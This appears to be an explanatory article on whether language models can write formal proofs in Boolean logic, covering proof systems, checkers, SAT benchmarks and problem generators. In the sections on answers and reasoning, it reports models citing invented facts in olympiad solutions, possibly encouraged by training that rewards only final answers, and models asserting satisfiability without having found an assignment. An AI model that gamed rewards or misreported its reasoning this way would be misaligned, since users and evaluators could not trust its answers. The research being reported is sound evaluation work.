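# Can language models construct formal proofs in Boolean logic?

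## What is a formal proof in Boolean logic?

Boolean logic, or propositional logic, studies the words "and", "or", "not" and "if ... then" and the statements built with them. It treats a simple statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" only as true or false and ignores its internal structure. George Boole developed an algebra for the subject in the mid-nineteenth century, and Gottlob Frege published the first modern axiom system for logic in 1879. A formal proof in this logic is a list of formulas in which every line is a premise, an axiom, or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier lines, so a short program can check whether the proof is correct.

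A language model is a program that is trained on a lot of text and writes text one small piece at a time. Its arguments are usually fluent but can still be invalid, and Boolean proofs offer a way to tell valid arguments from ones that are only fluent. In *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write proofs in a very spare system. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 well-known models, mostly on proofs closer in style to those in a logic textbook.

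### Formulas, truth and entailment

The smallest formulas are atoms, which are letters such as p, q and r that each stand for a statement that is either true or false. Connectives join them into larger formulas. The formula ¬p ("not p") is true when p is false, p∧q ("p and q") when both parts are true, and p∨q ("p or q") when at least one is. The formula p→q ("p implies q") is false only when p is true and q is false. So, unlike in ordinary English, an implication with a false first part counts as true even if its two parts are unrelated. The formulas p→(q→r) and (p→q)→r differ only in their brackets, but they have different meanings.

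A truth assignment gives every atom a value, and those values settle the value of every formula built from the atoms. Three atoms have eight possible assignments:

| Row | p | q | r | p→q | q→r | p→r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | T | T | T |
| 2 | T | T | F | T | F | F |
| 3 | T | F | T | F | T | T |
| 4 | T | F | F | F | T | F |
| 5 | F | T | T | T | T | T |
| 6 | F | T | F | T | F | T |
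| 7 | F | F | T | T | T | T |
| 8 | F | F | F | T | T | T |

Premises entail a goal when the goal is true under every assignment that makes all the premises true. Suppose the premises are p→q and q→r and the goal is p→r. Both premises are true in rows 1, 5, 7 and 8, and p→r is true in all four, so the entailment holds. The other rows don't matter because at least one premise is false in each. A tautology, such as p→p or p→(q→p), is true in every row of its table, so it is entailed even without premises.

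A truth table can settle any question of entailment, but it needs a row for each of the 2ⁿ assignments to n atoms, which is more than a billion rows for 30 atoms. A proof can be much shorter. *Propositional Logic*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with six atoms whose table would take 64 rows and 1,408 separate calculations, while a derivation of the same conclusion takes 18 lines.

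### A proof in a Hilbert system

A proof system fixes which axioms and which steps a proof may use. Hilbert systems, which take their name from the mathematician David Hilbert, keep both to a minimum. In the version that Xia and colleagues chose, implication is the only connective, and there are two axiom schemas:

- A1: A→(B→A)
- A2: (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C))

The capital letters are placeholders. Replacing each letter with any formula, using the same formula wherever that letter appears, gives an axiom that a proof can use at any point. A1 means that if A is true, it stays true under any further condition B. A2 means that if B implies C whenever A holds, and B is true whenever A holds, then C is true whenever A holds. The only rule is modus ponens, which derives B from A and A→B.

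A proof in this system is a numbered list of formulas, each with a justification. A line may be one of the premises. It may be an instance of A1 or A2, with the substitution written out. Or it may follow by modus ponens from two lines that come before it (the word "before" matters, since otherwise a proof could argue in a circle). The proof is valid if every justification is correct and the goal appears as one of the lines. Xia and colleagues illustrate the definition with transitivity, the same entailment as in the table above:

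| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (q→r)→(p→(q→r)) | A1 with A = q→r, B = p |
| 2 | q→r | premise |
| 3 | p→(q→r) | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (p→(q→r))→((p→q)→(p→r)) | A2 with A = p, B = q, C = r |
| 5 | (p→q)→(p→r) | modus ponens, lines 4 and 3 |
| 6 | p→q | premise |
| 7 | p→r | modus ponens, lines 5 and 6 |

Lines 1 to 3 derive p→(q→r) from the premise q→r. Lines 4 and 5 distribute p over the implication to get (p→q)→(p→r), and the other premise, p→q, then gives p→r. Line 1 looks pointless at first, which is typical of proofs in this style. Even a formula as obvious as p→p takes five lines to prove from these axioms. Mathematicians avoid this tedium by proving such results once and citing them by name. According to Metamath's *Theorem syl*, a page in an online library of machine-checked proofs, the transitivity step is the library's most frequently cited result.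 The bare system has no named results, so a proof must repeat these lines each time it uses transitivity.

Soundness and completeness connect proofs with truth tables. A system is sound if a valid proof exists only where the premises entail the goal, and complete if a valid proof exists wherever they do. The system of A1, A2 and modus ponens is sound but not complete. For example, Peirce's law, ((p→q)→p)→p, is a tautology whose only connective is implication, but it cannot be proved in this system. Metamath describes it as the formula that turns the weaker logic of implication into the classical one when added to it. The Internet Encyclopedia's system adds a third schema, for negation, and is complete. Anyone who sets problems in the two-schema system therefore needs more than a truth table to make sure that a proof exists.

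### The same goal in natural deduction

In 1934 Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently described natural deduction, a kind of proof system much closer to the way people argue. Its distinguishing feature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021), is the subproof, a stretch of a proof that depends on a temporary assumption. Each connective typically has rules for introducing and eliminating it. The rule for eliminating an implication is modus ponens. To introduce A→B, the prover assumes A, derives B, and then writes A→B outside the subproof. This discharges the assumption, which means that A→B no longer depends on A being true.

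| Line | Formula | Justification | Temporary assumption in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p→q | premise | none |
| 2 | q→r | premise | none |
| 3 | p | assumption | p |
| 4 | q | →-elimination, lines 1 and 3 | p |
| 5 | r | →-elimination, lines 2 and 4 | p |
| 6 | p→r | →-introduction, lines 3 to 5 | none |

This proof is only one line shorter than the Hilbert proof, but it is far easier to read. Its longest formula contains two occurrences of atoms, while line 4 of the Hilbert proof contains seven. However, it requires keeping track of assumptions. The r on line 5 holds only under the assumption p, so no line may cite it after line 6 discharges p. In a Hilbert proof, every line follows from the premises alone, so any later line may use it.

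Natural deduction also has more rules to learn. The textbook version in the Internet Encyclopedia has nine inference rules, ten replacement rules and two extra techniques, while the encyclopedia's Hilbert system has three schemas and one rule. Xia and colleagues picked a Hilbert system because they believed a minimal set of rules would be easier for a model to learn. That was a guess, and a minimal set could have been harder to learn, since fewer rules mean longer proofs and bulkier formulas. Arkoudas and Batzoglou preferred natural deduction and wrote most of their tasks in NDL, a version small enough to explain in a short prompt.

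For implication alone, the two implication rules of natural deduction prove exactly what A1, A2 and modus ponens prove. The deduction theorem gives a mechanical way to turn a Hilbert proof of B from the premise A into a Hilbert proof of A→B without that premise, but the new proof can be much longer. Lines 1 to 5 of the Hilbert proof above derive (p→q)→(p→r) from the premise q→r. When the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy converts those five lines into a proof of (q→r)→((p→q)→(p→r)) from no premises, the result has thirteen lines, and the first cites a theorem already proved elsewhere. In natural deduction, the same change adds one line, which discharges one more assumption.

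### How a checker finds a fault

Suppose someone copies out the Hilbert proof and misplaces the brackets on line 3, writing (p→q)→r instead of p→(q→r), but changes nothing else. A tired reader could easily miss the error, because the line still cites modus ponens and lines 1 and 2, and the proof still ends with a conclusion that follows from the premises.

A proof checker goes through the list one line at a time. Line 1 matches A1 under the given substitution, and line 2 is one of the premises. For line 3, the program splits the formula on line 1 at its main arrow, which gives q→r on the left and p→(q→r) on the right. The left part must be identical to line 2, and it is. The right part must be identical to line 3, but line 3 has p→q to the left of its main arrow instead of p, so the program rejects the proof there. The premises also do not entail the altered line, because when p, q and r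 are all false (row 8 of the truth table), both premises are true and (p→q)→r is false.

A proof can also fail without containing a false step. With line 3 restored, all seven formulas are the right ones, and each follows from the premises. But if line 7 cites lines 4 and 6 instead of 5 and 6, the checker still rejects the proof, because modus ponens does not yield p→r from lines 4 and 6.

Watt (2026), in *A Computational Toolkit for Engagement and Scalable Assessment*, describes Logicat, a proof checker for a large logic course at the University of Waterloo. Watt remarks that human students often make this kind of mistake, handing in proofs with a plausible overall shape in which an early line does not follow from the rule it cites. The example is transitivity again, in a natural-deduction notation where every line carries its own list of premises. On the second line of the faulty proof,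 the student justifies B by claiming that it is in the list, but the list contains only A→B, B→C and A. Logicat stops at that line because the student cited the wrong reason, even though B does follow from the list by one application of modus ponens.

### Why checking is easier than finding

A program checks each line of a proof by comparing it only with the premises, with a schema, or with the two earlier lines it cites, so the total work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length, measured in symbols. Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, built a verification system around this fact and reported that it checked all of set.mm, a large library of mathematics that includes 71 theorems from a standard list of 100 targets for formalisation, in under 200 milliseconds. Such a program can also be small. *Carnap Ten Years Later* (2026), which adopts Carneiro's format for a system that handles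 many different logics, gives the verifier's size priority over its speed, on the grounds that one person should be able to understand the whole program.

One way to find a proof is to work forwards from the premises, adding axiom instances and the results of modus ponens until the goal is reached. But A1 alone has infinitely many instances, and nothing in the premises p→q and q→r singles out the one used on line 1.

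Working backwards from the goal is more orderly. The goal p→r is neither a premise nor an instance of A1 or A2, so it has to come from modus ponens, which requires picking a formula f and proving both f and f→(p→r). Any formula could serve as f. A good choice is p→q, because it is a premise, which leaves (p→q)→(p→r) to prove. The right choice for that step is p→(q→r), because (p→(q→r))→((p→q)→(p→r)) is an instance of A2. This leaves p→(q→r) to prove, and q→r works because it is a premise and (q→r)→(p→(q→r)) is an instance of A1. The search ends here, after three lucky picks. If the first pick had been q, the search would have failed, because it would have required a proof of q from premises that do not entail it.

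Natural deduction narrows the prover's choices considerably. A goal of the form p→r almost determines the first step, which is to assume p and try to derive r. Other goals provide less guidance, so the prover again has to decide which intermediate formula to try to derive.

László Kalmár's 1935 completeness proof, which the Internet Encyclopedia sets out in full, gives an algorithm for writing proofs in Boolean logic. It derives the goal separately under each truth assignment, then merges the cases in pairs until none are left. This always works when the goal is a tautology, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou's statement that there is no standard algorithm for writing proofs in nontrivial proof systems is a little too strong for Boolean logic. However, the algorithm has to go through all 2ⁿ cases for n variables, which makes its proofs impractically long for all but small problems. Cleverer methods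 do much better on many problems, but deciding whether premises entail a goal is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

### What a language model does when asked for a proof

The model receives the premises, the goal and usually some account of the permitted steps, and it writes the proof line by line. It has no built-in checker. It generates the words "modus ponens, lines 1 and 2" the same way it generates any other text, and it may write them because lines of that kind usually end that way. In an extreme example, Xia and colleagues gave a Llama 3 model, before any training on proofs, a problem that needs only its two premises and a single use of modus ponens. The model listed the goal itself as an assumption on its first line, and from the eighth line onwards it wrote the goal repeatedly, each time with the label "Deducted".

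The order of writing adds another difficulty. The instance of A1 came last in the backward search for transitivity, but it is line 1 of the finished proof. A model that writes the proof directly has to produce that line before anything it has written shows why the line is needed.

Researchers can get better proofs from a model in several ways. Few-shot prompting puts some solved examples into the prompt without changing the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Xia and colleagues showed their models one, three, six or nine worked proofs. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on examples of one task. A third approach is to use a reasoning model, which developers train, largely by rewarding successful attempts, to write a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI's o-series and DeepSeek's R1 were early examples. Such a model can try q as the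 intermediate formula in its working, fail to complete the proof, go back and try p→q, and only then write line 1.

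## Why ask a model for a proof instead of an answer?

An easier way to test a model's logic than asking for a proof is to give it some premises and a goal and ask whether the premises entail the goal, yes or no. A program can work out the correct answers and mark the replies at once. But random guessing gets about half of these questions right, and a model that has learned which kinds of problem usually have the answer "yes" can do much better than that without deriving anything.

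Much of the evidence comes from a closely related problem, satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any truth assignment makes every formula in a set true. Premises entail a goal exactly when the premises and the negation of the goal are unsatisfiable together. Any method for one problem therefore also solves the other, as *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2024) points out.

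*SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four conditions about three musicians: Carol performs rock; either Carol does not perform rock or Bob performs jazz; either Bob does not perform jazz or Alice does; and Alice does not perform jazz. The four conditions cannot all hold, because the first two imply that Bob performs jazz, and the third then implies that Alice does too, which contradicts the fourth. This is the transitivity example again. "Not p or q" means the same as p→q, so the conditions are p, p→q, q→r and ¬r, and p and ¬r together are equivalent to the negation of p→r.

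One assignment that meets every condition is enough to show that a puzzle is satisfiable. Without the condition on Alice, for example, Carol can perform rock while Bob and Alice perform jazz, and anyone can check this against the three remaining conditions. To show that a puzzle is unsatisfiable, one has to go through every assignment or prove it by deriving a contradiction step by step. A puzzle with 36 atoms, the average in SATBench, has almost 69 billion assignments. For entailment, this means that a single row of the truth table can justify a "no", but a "yes" needs a proof.

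### Counting rules instead of applying them

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed how far a model can get by relying on surface statistics. They trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, on a family of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists some atoms that are true and some rules, such as "if A and B, then C", and asks whether a particular atom follows. A problem has 5 to 30 atoms and at most four times as many rules, and no rule contains "or" or "not". A simple procedure called forward chaining solves all of these problems. It applies every rule whose conditions are known to be true, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats.

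BERT is large enough to run this procedure. The researchers set its weights by hand so that each layer after the first carried out one round of forward chaining, and this version solved every problem up to ten rounds deep. They then trained an ordinary BERT on examples generated in two ways. In the first, they picked facts and rules at random and worked out which atoms followed. In the second, they chose which atoms would be true and then picked facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce any problem in the family, so a model that had learned forward chaining should do equally well on examples from either. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the number of reasoning steps a problem requires.

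| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rules first | rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| rules first | truth values first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| truth values first | truth values first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| truth values first | rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of both didn't solve the problem. The new model did well on fresh problems from the mixture, but a slight change to the second method lowered its accuracy to 55.2% at six steps.

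One cue that BERT used was the number of rules. Adding a rule can never stop an atom from following, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true". Among the rules-first problems, the answer is "true" for about half of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. The researchers built a training set in which the number of rules, up to 80, did not predict the answer. A BERT trained on it scored 68.1% instead of 57.3% on the six-step problems of the other kind. Removing every cue is impractical because cues combine. Among rules-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have the answer "true", rising to 99.1% for those that also have 58 rules of a certain average length. Balancing that one combination would take at least 56 times as much raw data.

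These numbers should not be applied to current models, because BERT gives its answer in one pass without writing out any steps. Even BERT may have learned something like the real procedure for shallow problems, since the rules-first model still scored 99.3% on two-step problems of the unfamiliar kind. The result still matters for how we test models, because the model scored almost perfectly on new problems from the same generator but failed on equally simple problems from another one.

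### Right answers with wrong working

Later models write out their working, so researchers can mark it separately from the answer. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) marked the two separately for questions that combine several facts, such as who Justin Bieber's brother is. A correct chain goes from Justin to his father Jeremy, and from Jeremy to his other son, Jaxon. The researchers matched each step to an entry in Freebase, a large database of facts, and accepted the reasoning only if the steps connected the question to the right answer. On average, six models, from Mistral 7B to ChatGPT, scored 15.8 points higher for answers than for reasoning on one set of questions and 16.4 points higher on another.

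Some of that gap probably comes from the method, since a valid chain fails the check if Freebase lacks one of its facts. A model may also answer a question about Bieber's brother from memory, which it can't do for formulas about p, q and r. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the gap grows with model size, but their figures support this on only one of the two sets. On the other, ChatGPT had a slightly smaller gap than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who tested much newer models, report that the gap is smaller for the best and largest ones.

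*Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger gap in competition mathematics. Seven evaluators, all with olympiad medals or research training, marked solutions to 455 problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists. On problems with a definite final answer, DeepSeek R1 got 63.2% of the answers right, but none of those came with a fully correct solution. For o3-mini, 48.3% of the answers were right, and 14.3% of those had a correct solution. For o1, the figures were 30.8% and 12.5%. These percentages may come from small counts (12.5% is one in eight), and all the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores don't show how well the systems of late 2026 perform. The most common fault in four of the five models was citing a false or invented fact. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only the final answer encourages this.

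Finding these errors took seven experts. In Boolean logic, a program can find such errors if the model writes its argument in a form the program can read.

### Marking the reasoning on SAT puzzles

SATBench has 2,100 puzzles like the one about the musicians. Wei and colleagues started from Boolean formulas, had GPT-4o turn them into stories, and confirmed the answers with a SAT solver, a program that decides satisfiability by systematic search. They tested 22 models without tools. On the hardest puzzles, with 31 to 50 conditions, average accuracy was 53.3%, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o mostly answered "satisfiable" on these, so it got 81.1% of the satisfiable puzzles right but only 18.9% of the unsatisfiable ones, for an accuracy of 50%. The best model overall, o4-mini, got 91.1% of the satisfiable puzzles and 65.0% of the unsatisfiable ones right.

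The prompt also required models to support their answers with an assignment if the puzzle was satisfiable or an explanation if it was not. GPT-4o judged this reasoning for the five strongest models. The scores are percentages over all difficulty levels.

| Model | Satisfiable: answer | Satisfiable: reasoning | Unsatisfiable: answer | Unsatisfiable: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95.0 | 73.2 | 83.6 | 74.1 |
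| DeepSeek R1 | 84.5 | 70.3 | 90.3 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.1 | 63.3 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.0 | 46.1 | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9 | 51.9 | 60.7 | 52.4 |

o4-mini comes first on answers, but R1 comes first on reasoning. The drop from answer to reasoning is larger on the satisfiable puzzles for every model, even though a single assignment is all the support they need. Wei and colleagues infer that models often say "satisfiable" without having found an assignment that works. I would be cautious about the exact size of the drop, though.

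People checked a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts and found 93% of them correct. Its main mistake was to reject sound reasoning because it missed part of an assignment, which exaggerates the drop. On unsatisfiable puzzles, it only had to check whether the explanation matched the conflict a solver had found, which is a looser standard than checking every step.

Correcting for guesses accounts for much of the gap between accuracy and sound reasoning in the strongest models. If a model solves a share s of the puzzles and guesses the rest with even odds, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, so s is twice the accuracy minus one. For o4-mini, an overall accuracy of 89.4% gives an s of 79%, and the judge accepted its reasoning on 73.7% of puzzles. For R1, an accuracy of 87.5% gives 75%, and the judge accepted 76.2%. But for QwQ-32B the formula gives 38% and the judge accepted 52.2%, so the correction can't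 replace checking the reasoning.

Newer models answer more accurately. On a test set of 525 SATBench puzzles, *SAT-RL* (2026) reports scores of 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 56.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 97.2% after training that used symbolic solvers. These scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2025 because the puzzles and conditions differ.

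Tasks that require more than a yes or no tend to be harder. *SATQuest* (2025) includes both a yes/no question and tasks such as finding a minimal set of clauses that conflict. Models generally did best on the yes/no question and much worse at finding minimal sets. Across all tasks, o3-mini scored 56% and DeepSeek R1 42%.

### Formulas that are hard to guess

For random formulas, we can calculate quite precisely where guessing stops working. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins three atoms or negated atoms with "or", as in p∨¬q∨r. This clause is false only when p is false, q is true and r is false, so it rules out one assignment in eight. With n atoms and m random clauses, an average of 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ assignments satisfy the whole formula. For 75 atoms, this average is around 20 million at 3.5 clauses per atom, but only about 0.04 at 5.5 clauses per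 atom, so at most about 4% of those formulas are satisfiable.

The change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable, called a phase transition, happens at about 4.27 clauses per atom and becomes sharper as the number of atoms grows. Far from this ratio, anyone can guess the answer with great confidence from the number of clauses per atom. That method doesn't help near the transition, where solvers also take longest. Madusanka and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test should draw its problems from this region.

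*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) compared models on formulas near the transition and on both sides of it. The paper presented each formula as a group's food likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose dishes that suited everyone or report that no such selection existed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well far from the transition, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near it. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model in the main comparison, did better near the transition than the others did anywhere. In its working, R1 tried values, ran into contradictions and went back, although it sometimes overlooked a clause or stopped before it had tried every option. R1's success is less impressive, and the other models' failure more surprising, because no formula had more than 10 atoms and a full truth table would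 have had at most 1,024 rows.

A model can also look competent because it favors one answer. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) gave 12 models formulas with 75 atoms and between 3.5 and 5.5 clauses per atom. Most of the models answered "satisfiable" nearly every time, so their accuracy was close to 100% on formulas with the fewest clauses per atom and close to zero on those with the most. Their average score would have depended mainly on which formulas the testers chose.

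To avoid this problem, the researchers built matched pairs. They took an unsatisfiable formula and made it satisfiable with a single edit, such as adding or removing a "not", replacing an atom or deleting a clause. A model got credit only if it judged both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy but no credit, and random guessing gets credit on 25% of pairs. With 25 atoms, GPT-5 got credit on 79% of pairs. The other models were around 50% accurate, and many got credit on fewer than 20% of pairs, which is worse than random guessing and a clear sign of bias towards one answer. At 50 atoms, GPT-5 fell to 35%, though only about a fifth of its runs finished in time.

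The newest model in that study is GPT-5, from August 2025, so these size limits describe an earlier generation of models. The design is still useful because the two formulas in a pair have almost the same length and ratio of clauses to atoms. A model that reliably tells them apart must be responding to the edit, but its two answers don't show whether it has a valid argument for either.

### What a proof adds and what it costs

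A model is far less likely to pass by luck when it has to write a proof instead of an answer. To pass on the transitivity problem in the Hilbert system, it has to write a sequence of lines that all follow by the rules, and being certain that p→r follows doesn't give it any of those lines. A cue such as the number of rules may suggest that a proof exists, but the model still has to find one. The checker needs neither a reference solution nor a second language model as judge. It accepts any valid proof and identifies the line where a faulty one fails. A model may still have found its proof by imitating examples from training, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

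When the question is whether the premises entail the goal, a proof can only support the answer "yes". If the answer is "no", no proof exists, but a model's failure to find one doesn't show this, because the model may have missed it. A test that covers both answers would ask for either a proof or an assignment that makes the premises true and the goal false.

Answer-only tests are easy to produce in bulk, because a solver can label as many formulas as a tester wants. They also don't depend on a particular proof system. A model may correctly identify why a goal follows but make a mistake when substituting into A1, so a proof score measures both logical ability and command of a notation. However, even a one-word answer has to be in an agreed format. Before training, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in *SAT-RL* scored 14.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and fewer than a fifth of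 its replies contained an answer that the marking program could read.

The strongest argument for asking only for an answer is that this is close to how people ordinarily use language models. Zhang, Chen and Chen point out that people already bring them scheduling, timetabling and packing problems, because describing such a problem in plain words is easier than encoding it for a solver. Someone who wants a timetable has little use for a derivation in natural deduction, and can check any timetable the model produces against their requirements. But if the model replies that no timetable is possible, they have nothing to check, and they can't tell from a high average score on other problems whether this answer is right.

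## How are proof-writing tasks built?

Researchers need many problems to train or test a model on proofs, and existing collections supply too few. Textbooks and the libraries of proof assistants contain proofs, but these use different systems and notations, and a model may have seen them in training. Researchers therefore write programs that generate problems. Such a program should produce an unlimited number of new problems of adjustable difficulty. It should also guarantee that each problem has a proof, since otherwise researchers can't tell whether the model failed or the problem was impossible. The problems should give little advantage to a model that has memorised a lot of mathematics. Marking is easy because a proof checker does it.

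A SAT solver can confirm that the premises entail the goal, but that doesn't guarantee a proof in the Hilbert system with A1, A2 and modus ponens. Peirce's law, for example, is a tautology that this system cannot prove. Xia and colleagues therefore build a proof first and then take the problem from it, so that each problem is sure to have one.

### Growing a proof from its goal

Their generator works backward from the goal to the premises, like the search for the transitivity proof. It never gets stuck, because it can turn any formula into a premise, whereas that search had to arrive at two given premises.

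1. Pick a random formula as the goal and make it the root of a tree.
2. Take a leaf of the tree, labelled h. Either stop there, which makes h a premise, or pick a random formula f and add two new leaves below h, labelled f and f→h. Modus ponens derives h from these two. If h happens to be an instance of A1 or A2, the program can instead close the leaf as an axiom.
3. Repeat step 2 until the tree reaches a set size or depth. Any leaves still open become premises.
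4. List the formulas so that each one comes after the two it follows from.

Suppose the program picks s→q as the goal and then q as f. The new leaves are q and q→(s→q), and the second is an instance of A1. For the leaf q, the program picks p, which gives the leaves p and p→q, and it stops at both. The finished proof has five lines:

| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | premise |
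| 2 | p→q | premise |
| 3 | q | modus ponens, lines 2 and 1 |
| 4 | q→(s→q) | A1 with A = q, B = s |
| 5 | s→q | modus ponens, lines 4 and 3 |

The model sees only the premises p and p→q and the goal s→q, and has to find lines 3 and 4 itself.

Extending a leaf takes the same time however large the tree is, because the program uses only h. A program that works forwards has to search the formulas it has already derived for a pair of the form f and f→g. 1,000 formulas make about a million ordered pairs, and ten times as many formulas make a hundred times as many pairs. Xia and colleagues note that hashing, a way of indexing the formulas, reduces this to nearly linear growth. Even with hashing, the forward method still has to find formulas that fit together, which the backward method avoids by creating them in matching pairs.

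The backward method's weakness is that it rarely produces axiom instances. For f→h to be an instance of A1, f has to be exactly the right-hand part of h, which is almost never true of a long random formula. In both solved examples that Xia and colleagues print, every leaf is a premise. Such problems need little search, because the goal is always at the right-hand end of some premise, and the formulas in front of it are the next ones to prove. The longer example has premises of the form X, Y and X→(Y→G), where G is the goal. Most of the difficulty is that X, Y and G are long nested implications, which the model has to copy exactly.

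The generator also doesn't guarantee that its own proof is the simplest. In the shorter example, where an untrained Llama 3 model kept repeating the goal, that goal has the form X→(p→((p→r)→p)). Everything after X is an instance of A1, and a second use of A1 puts X in front, so the goal is a tautology and can be proved without either premise.

### Filtering random formulas

Arkoudas and Batzoglou exclude goals of that kind from the basic tasks of ProofGrid, their collection of 15 proof tasks. They generate the premises and the goal at random and keep a problem only if it meets several conditions, using a SAT solver to check the logical ones. The premises must entail the goal, and every premise must be needed for the entailment. The premises must also be consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction. The goal must not be a tautology or contain atoms that are missing from the premises,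 and no two formulas may be identical.

This filter is enough for a complete natural-deduction system, where every entailment has a proof, but it would not be enough for the two-schema Hilbert system. The program also removes duplicates that differ only in their letters or the order of their premises. For example, deriving ¬A from A→B, B→C and ¬C is the same problem as deriving ¬C from C→D, ¬E and D→E.

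A solver's verdict doesn't include a natural-deduction proof. A test that accepts any valid proof doesn't need one, but training on worked examples does, and the backward generator supplies a proof with every problem. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2025) released more than 10,000 problems and their proofs with the first version of ProofGrid. Later models may have trained on these, so testing them on unseen problems would require new ones from the generator.

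### Many problems from one proof

Random generation seldom produces several proofs with the same structure. Xia and colleagues add them with a method they call Template Transformation, which replaces each atom in a proof with a formula, using the same formula wherever that atom appears. In their example, based on the transitivity proof, p becomes a→b, q becomes a, and r becomes b→a (the letters here are simplified).

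| Line | Original | Transformed | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (q→r)→(p→(q→r)) | (a→(b→a))→((a→b)→(a→(b→a))) | A1 |
| 2 | q→r | a→(b→a) | premise |
| 3 | p→(q→r) | (a→b)→(a→(b→a)) | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | (p→(q→r))→((p→q)→(p→r)) | ((a→b)→(a→(b→a)))→(((a→b)→a)→((a→b)→(b→a))) | A2 |
| 5 | (p→q)→(p→r) | ((a→b)→a)→((a→b)→(b→a)) | modus ponens, lines 4 and 3 |
| 6 | p→q | (a→b)→a | premise |
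| 7 | p→r | (a→b)→(b→a) | modus ponens, lines 5 and 6 |

The new proof is valid because every line is still justified after the change. Lines that cite a premise still match it, since the problem's premises change too. An instance of A1 or A2 is still an instance, because any formula can replace the letters in those schemas. Modus ponens still applies because both copies of the formula it matches change in the same way.

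During training, Xia and colleagues transform each problem with a probability of 70%, replacing every atom with a random formula that has at most four variables and four levels of nesting, so that the model learns the pattern of the proof instead of particular strings of letters. They compare this to rotating and reflecting photographs of cats when training an image classifier, so that it learns what a cat looks like from any angle.

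A transformed problem can be logically easier than the original, even though it looks harder. The original proof needed q→r as a premise. In the new proof, the corresponding premise on line 2, a→(b→a), is an instance of A1, so it no longer has to be given as a premise.

### Testing for more than memory

Xia and colleagues propose four tests of whether a trained model reasons or only repeats what it has memorised. All four are black-box tests, which means they rely only on the model's output. One checks whether a model that can solve a problem can also solve transformed versions of it. Another uses deeper proofs than those in the training data, and a third uses wider expressions, which have more variables than those in the training data. The last checks whether the model can find several different proofs of the same goal.

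In the experiments, width means something slightly different. The researchers keep the depth fixed and replace simple variables with nested implications, so p→q has width 0 and (p→q)→r has width 1. The width test is therefore partly a test of transformation. The researchers report accuracy by depth and by width but give no score for diversity.

Diversity is also the least convincing of the four criteria. A conventional theorem prover that returns the same correct proof every time would fail it, even though the prover isn't guessing. The criterion does affect marking, because the checker has to accept any valid proof. The tautology above, for instance, has one proof that uses both premises and another that uses neither.

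Changing the generator exposed BERT's weakness on SimpleLogic, but none of these tests does that. A model could pass the tests for depth and width by learning that the goal always appears at the end of a premise. Using that pattern is a sound way to solve these problems, but it wouldn't help with many others.

### What ProofGrid leaves out

Arkoudas and Batzoglou designed ProofGrid mainly to test existing models without further training. They want most tasks to separate stronger models from weaker ones, and they rule out making tasks harder with trick questions or obscure rules. The formulas contain only letters and connectives, so knowing facts about numbers or geometry doesn't help. Knowing logic still helps, because a model that has read many textbook proofs has seen how to argue by cases or by contradiction.

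Like the description of NDL in the prompt, the problems and solutions are short, usually no more than a few pages, so lack of room doesn't explain a model's failures. A model can run out of room in puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, where the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disc. The solution to that puzzle also follows a fixed pattern, so a large version mostly tests whether a model can keep up a long routine.

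ProofGrid also excludes problems that a standard program can solve, such as SAT. Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue that a model could not realistically write and debug a proof-finding program during a task. Their argument is reasonable for their experiments, in which models answered in a single call without tools. It is less convincing for a model that can run code, at least on the basic problems. Three quarters of the 400 basic proof-writing problems have at most three atoms, so Kalmár's method would have to merge at most eight cases for each.

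### Why not use Lean?

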